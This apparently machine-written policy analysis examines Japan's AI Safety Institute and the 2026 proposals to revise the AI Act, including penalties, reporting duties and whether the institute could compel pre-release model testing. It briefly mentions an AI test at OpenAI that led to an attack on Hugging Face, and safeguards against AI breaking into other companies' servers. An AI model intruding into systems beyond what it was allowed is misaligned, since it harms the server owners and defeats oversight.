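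Short secondments make it harder for the institute to build up experience. An official who spends six months learning the work and leaves after a year gives it only six useful months. The LDP reasonably replies that every ministry needs people who understand AI safety, and secondees take that knowledge home. Secondments are therefore a good way to train the rest of government, but they don't suit a testing team that has to improve its methods from one model to the next.

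A larger J-AISI could also duplicate the work of the national research institutes AIST, RIKEN, NICT and NII, or hire away their experts. Working group members wanted to preserve the variety of the institutes' research but also thought Japan had spread its people and money too widely. They suggested strengthening the whole system around J-AISI without moving everyone there.

The Cabinet Office interviewed all four institutes in March. It proposed to map their work, identify gaps and, if necessary, revise their agreements with J-AISI. This should prevent some duplication. But J-AISI would still have to persuade or pay the institutes to fill the gaps, as it plans to do with AIST's work on robots.

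The working group advised J-AISI to set priorities according to its resources and the time available. The Cabinet Office had given the institute four activities: making standards and benchmarks, evaluating AI, collecting and sharing information, and leading international cooperation. Members also discussed calming public fears about AI and supporting national security. One suggested that the Cabinet Office's AI policy office could take over public communication if J-AISI had no time for it. Another replied that separate efforts for the public, companies and government would spread a small staff too thinly, so J-AISI should combine those efforts and then decide what came first.

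The roadmap only partly follows this advice. It puts building a test environment before running evaluations, but also has J-AISI expanding all four activities within three years. Of the 13 officials the Cabinet Office sought, five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification, and three on security.

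## Whether the law should back evaluation, autumn 2026

In October 2026 the Japanese government began to revise the AI Act, which is the obvious place to put any evaluation powers. By the end of November it had outlined a bill that would impose safety duties on providers of the most capable AI, penalise companies that defy the government, and give J-AISI a wider role. The published drafts leave open whether a company would have to let J-AISI test its models.

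### The law in force

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office says Japan needed the law because it was slow to develop and use AI and many people worried about the risks. Most of the Act is about promoting AI.

Article 16 contains the state's main tools for dealing with companies. The state gathers information on how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed someone's rights or interests. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, explains that neither article carries a penalty.

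The government chose this approach deliberately. In *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report that led to the Act, two advisory panels argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that strict rules could make them hesitate to develop new services. The panels wanted regulation only where voluntary efforts would not be enough, and thought that even a duty without a penalty would have some effect. They also cited a 17-country survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and 13% thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. The panels listed existing laws for most of the risks they considered but found none for the risk of people losing control of a very advanced AI.

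Article 16 works only if companies answer the government's inquiries. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group wrote that some had not cooperated. It did not name the companies or the inquiries, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The finding is a good reason to require companies to answer, but it is weaker support for compulsory testing, since it does not show that any developer has refused to let J-AISI examine a model.

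### The working group and its first draft

The working group met for the first time on 28 October. It has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA, and an official from a committee of the business federation Keidanren. Its task was to review the law in light of fears that people could misuse highly capable AI, or that such AI could behave unexpectedly and endanger lives.

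Three of the members, Keiji Tonomura, Jun Okada and Naoto Ikegai, had helped write *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* in February 2024, a paper for an LDP project team on whether frontier models needed their own law. The LDP drew on the drafting group's ideas that spring when it called for a minimal legal framework for extremely risky models. The 2025 Act included no binding rules of that kind.

At the first meeting, members said that Article 16 worked in some respects but not in others, and that the time might have come to make some disclosure compulsory. One problem was that the article assumes somebody's rights have already been infringed, so it is unclear whether the government can use it to request a report when harm is only likely. Members also noted that industry-specific laws mostly govern how people use AI, and leave the development and testing of models unregulated.

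Others urged caution, arguing that a company that cannot tell whether a rule applies to it may hold back unnecessarily, and that a rule Japan cannot enforce abroad would burden only Japanese companies. Members also raised emergency orders, penalties without a prior order, and open-weight models whose developers nobody can identify.

On 11 November the Cabinet Office presented a first draft. It divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of capability, and risks into a specified group and all others. Only the specified risks of highly capable AI would need new binding rules. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three combinations. The draft gave rules for providers of AI services priority over rules for users, because criminal law and industry rules already cover much of what users do.

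This first draft included a safety duty, reports to the government, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. J-AISI's role was still open for discussion. The government planned to publish its full reform plan by the end of the year, according to a Kyodo report summarised in IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026).

### The five items of 18 November

A week later the working group circulated an outline of its conclusions. The outline separated two kinds of reporting and added J-AISI to the matters the law should cover.

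| Item | What the law would contain |
|---|---|
| Safety duty | Providers must take measures to protect people from specified AI risks |
| Reporting | Providers must report serious harm and answer government requests for information |
| Recommendations and orders | The government may tell a provider to improve its safety measures |
| Penalties | Providers may face punishment for breaching a reporting duty or an order |
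| J-AISI | The institute would have a wider role |

The risks are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption. The working group rejected a single law covering all AI risks and saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI.

The rules would cover a provider if its AI were capable enough to play a central part in causing such harm and enough people in Japan used the service. The group considered exempting specialised services with little potential for harm. It was also reluctant to impose the same duties on a company that only builds another firm's model into a product. A bank whose chatbot uses a foreign model, for example, could leave the main safety measures to the model's provider.

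Foreign services would be covered because Japanese people use them every day. The 2025 interim report had already noted that foreign companies provide most of the generative AI used in Japan and that exempting them would put domestic companies at a disadvantage.

The penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a provider with poor safeguards would risk punishment only after failing to respond to the government. This would let a company correct an honest mistake, but the first serious failure might go unpunished even if the company had been careless.

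The group set no capability threshold. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations, and California and some other US states use 10^26. Computing is easy to count, but one member expected the amount needed for a given ability to fall, and wanted the law to consider measured abilities as well. If the government relied on developers to measure those abilities, a company could influence whether the law applied to it. J-AISI could check the developers' results only if it had access to the model and people able to test it.

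### The bill outline of 27 November

On 27 November the government outlined a draft bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. A longer version of the report in Tuoi Tre News (2026) adds that providers would have to report serious incidents, and that the government could punish companies that disobeyed its orders. The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

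According to a Kyodo report that IT Home summarised on 29 November, the safety measures would require AI to refuse questions about cyberattack methods or the production of biological weapons. Companies would also have to prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers. If the government found a company's measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements, then issue an order, and impose a penalty only if the company still refused. Users would not face penalties.

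*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), on a small technology news site, gives the most detailed account of the bill. It describes fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year, inspections of company premises and penalties for false reports. The government could also name companies that ignored it. J-AISI would assess what AI systems can do and whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill would go to the ordinary Diet session of 2027. The penalties and J-AISI's role are less certain than the rest, because neither the Jiji report nor the summary of Kyodo's report includes them.

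A fine of 100 million yen would be small for a leading AI company. The maximum in Europe is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the American state laws allow civil penalties of up to $1 million. A company that wanted to keep its Japanese customers might care more about a public finding that its product was unsafe.

### Whether J-AISI could demand a model

A "wider role" for J-AISI could mean advising the government on companies' reports, testing products already on sale, or examining models before release. Only the last would usually require a developer to hand over something outsiders cannot otherwise obtain.

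A power to demand information may not include the power to demand access to a model. A company can describe its safeguards in a report without letting anyone try to break them. Inspections might go further, but the Tokyo office of an American company probably wouldn't have a copy of an unreleased model. The law would need to state whether the company must provide access, to which version, for how long and with which safeguards switched off.

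The rule about use in Japan is also hard to apply to a new model, which has no Japanese users before release. According to Faisal, the government would designate providers by the size of their user base and the performance of their products. A company's duties might extend to its next model if designation covered everything it made, but pre-release evaluation would remain voluntary if designation covered only services already in use.

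Suppose an American developer with millions of users in Japan plans to release a new model in four weeks. J-AISI asks for two weeks of access to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks. The company declines because its engineers are busy and American testers have already examined the model.

Under today's law, the company can release the model on schedule. The government can ask for information and offer advice, but it cannot punish a refusal. J-AISI could test the model once it was on sale, as far as the terms of service allowed. It could also ask UK AISI for its findings, though the British institute might have promised to keep them confidential.

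Under the November proposals, the refusal would probably still be lawful, unless the final bill gave J-AISI a right of access. After release, the government would gain the power to demand a report on the safeguards, and J-AISI could test the public version. If the testers got working attack code from it, the government could recommend a repair, order one, and eventually seek a penalty. But the penalty would be for the weak safeguards and the company's failure to fix them, not for the refusal, and people might already have used the model in attacks.

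The government might try to recommend the J-AISI test itself as a safety measure. The company could reply that the Diet had never created a duty to undergo the test. The working group wanted companies to be able to predict their obligations, so it would be better to settle this in the bill than in an argument four weeks before a release.

Under a mandatory testing rule, the company would have to provide access before offering the model in Japan. If it refused, the government could order it to comply and then fine it or block the release, depending on the law. The company might cooperate, release the model in Japan later than elsewhere, or not release it there at all. Lawmakers would also have to decide what should happen if J-AISI found a danger.

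Such a rule would need a time limit for J-AISI too. J-AISI has too few testers to examine several frontier models at once, so without a limit companies could wait months. But a limit might force J-AISI to let a model through after a superficial test, and the company could then advertise that it had passed.

### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office did not publish the submissions of Sakana AI and OpenAI.

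Anthropic called companies' voluntary efforts "insufficient" and supported clear, binding rules and government supervision, limited to developers of the most advanced models. Its proposals included reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted every country to accept the same model evaluation and report, and asked Japan to accept reports under the Hiroshima AI Process as meeting part of the legal duty.

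Google advised against a "rigid approach" and opposed duties that apply before a company offers its AI. It wanted incident reporting to fit the existing rules on cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. It argued that safety standards should apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its home country or whether its models are open-weight.

SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, accepted that the government might require reports. It asked the government to limit them to what was necessary and to protect trade secrets. It also wanted the law to work equally well for companies and servers outside Japan, so that the cost of safety did not fall mainly on domestic developers.

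The November outline includes much of this: consistency with foreign rules, protection for secrets, less duplicated paperwork and coverage of foreign services. The companies disagree mainly about timing. Google's position would rule out compulsory tests before release, while Anthropic's would allow them if developers did not have to repeat the same test in every country.

Business groups' views on the 2026 proposals are harder to establish. The minutes of the first meeting do not identify speakers, so they do not show what the Keidanren official thought. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation headed by Hiroshi Mikitani, supported a system that would promote innovation in its *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025). It also called better safety an urgent need, because worries about unreliable AI were discouraging companies from using it. But it was commenting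 on the proposals behind the original Act, so its support cannot be assumed to cover the new penalties.

### Secrets, repeated tests and foreign companies

Trade secrets are a serious concern, but they do not rule out testing. J-AISI can learn a great deal by sending questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Some tests require deeper access, such as to a version of the model with its safeguards removed. A law could reserve this access for the gravest risks and punish officials who leak what they learn.

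J-AISI would also have to rely less on contractors and people with other jobs. A developer could reasonably object if a tester examined its unreleased model and returned to a competitor a few months later. Permanent staff, restrictions on later employment and a closed testing team would address much of that concern, but they would cost money and might make it harder to recruit from industry.

Anthropic's proposal for shared evaluations would reduce the burden on companies. J-AISI could accept a British test of a model's hacking skills and spend its time on Japanese-language attacks or on products common in Japan. To rely on foreign tests safely, it would need to see the methods and detailed results as well as the conclusions. It would also need a way to run its own test if foreign results were late or incomplete. The interruption of UK AISI's access in September showed how a dispute in one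 country could delay everyone who depended on that country's results.

Enforcement abroad is likely to be uneven. The 2025 interim report suggested working through a foreign company's Japanese branch or representative. That might work with a company that has an office and paying customers in Japan, but it would do little against a developer with neither, or against an open-weight model already in circulation. J-AISI could still test an open-weight model and warn the companies using it.

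A law based on services in Japan could also miss dangers inside a foreign laboratory, such as the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The government could apply a duty to stop AI from entering other companies' servers to such a test only if it showed that the duty covered internal testing in the United States. Even then, enforcing the law would depend on American cooperation.

### Adviser and inspector

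J-AISI depends on companies' goodwill to advise them, and would also need it to run the voluntary tests the LDP wants it to take on. If its findings could lead to penalties, a company might stop asking for help, or show the institute only the tests that went well.

The November proposals reduce this problem by giving the government the power to issue recommendations and orders. J-AISI could provide the technical evidence, and officials elsewhere would decide how to act on it. The Cabinet Office already describes the institute as neutral, and this division would help it stay neutral. But companies would still know that a J-AISI report could lead to a recommendation or order.

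The government could protect information that a company volunteered, for example by agreeing not to base a penalty on it if the company fixed the problem promptly. This protection would need an exception for immediate danger, because an institute that discovered a working route to a biological weapon would have to report it, even if that harmed its relationship with the company. J-AISI could also assign different people to advice and formal assessments, though that would be difficult with its current staff.

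Alternatively, Japan could require developers to evaluate their own models and give J-AISI the results. The EU already requires self-evaluation for models with systemic risk. J-AISI could check a sample of the results by repeating some of the tests, which would take fewer people than examining every model from scratch. Developers would still choose many of the methods, and could overlook or understate a danger. To catch this, J-AISI would need enough skilled people to recognise doubtful results and the right to run further tests when it found them.
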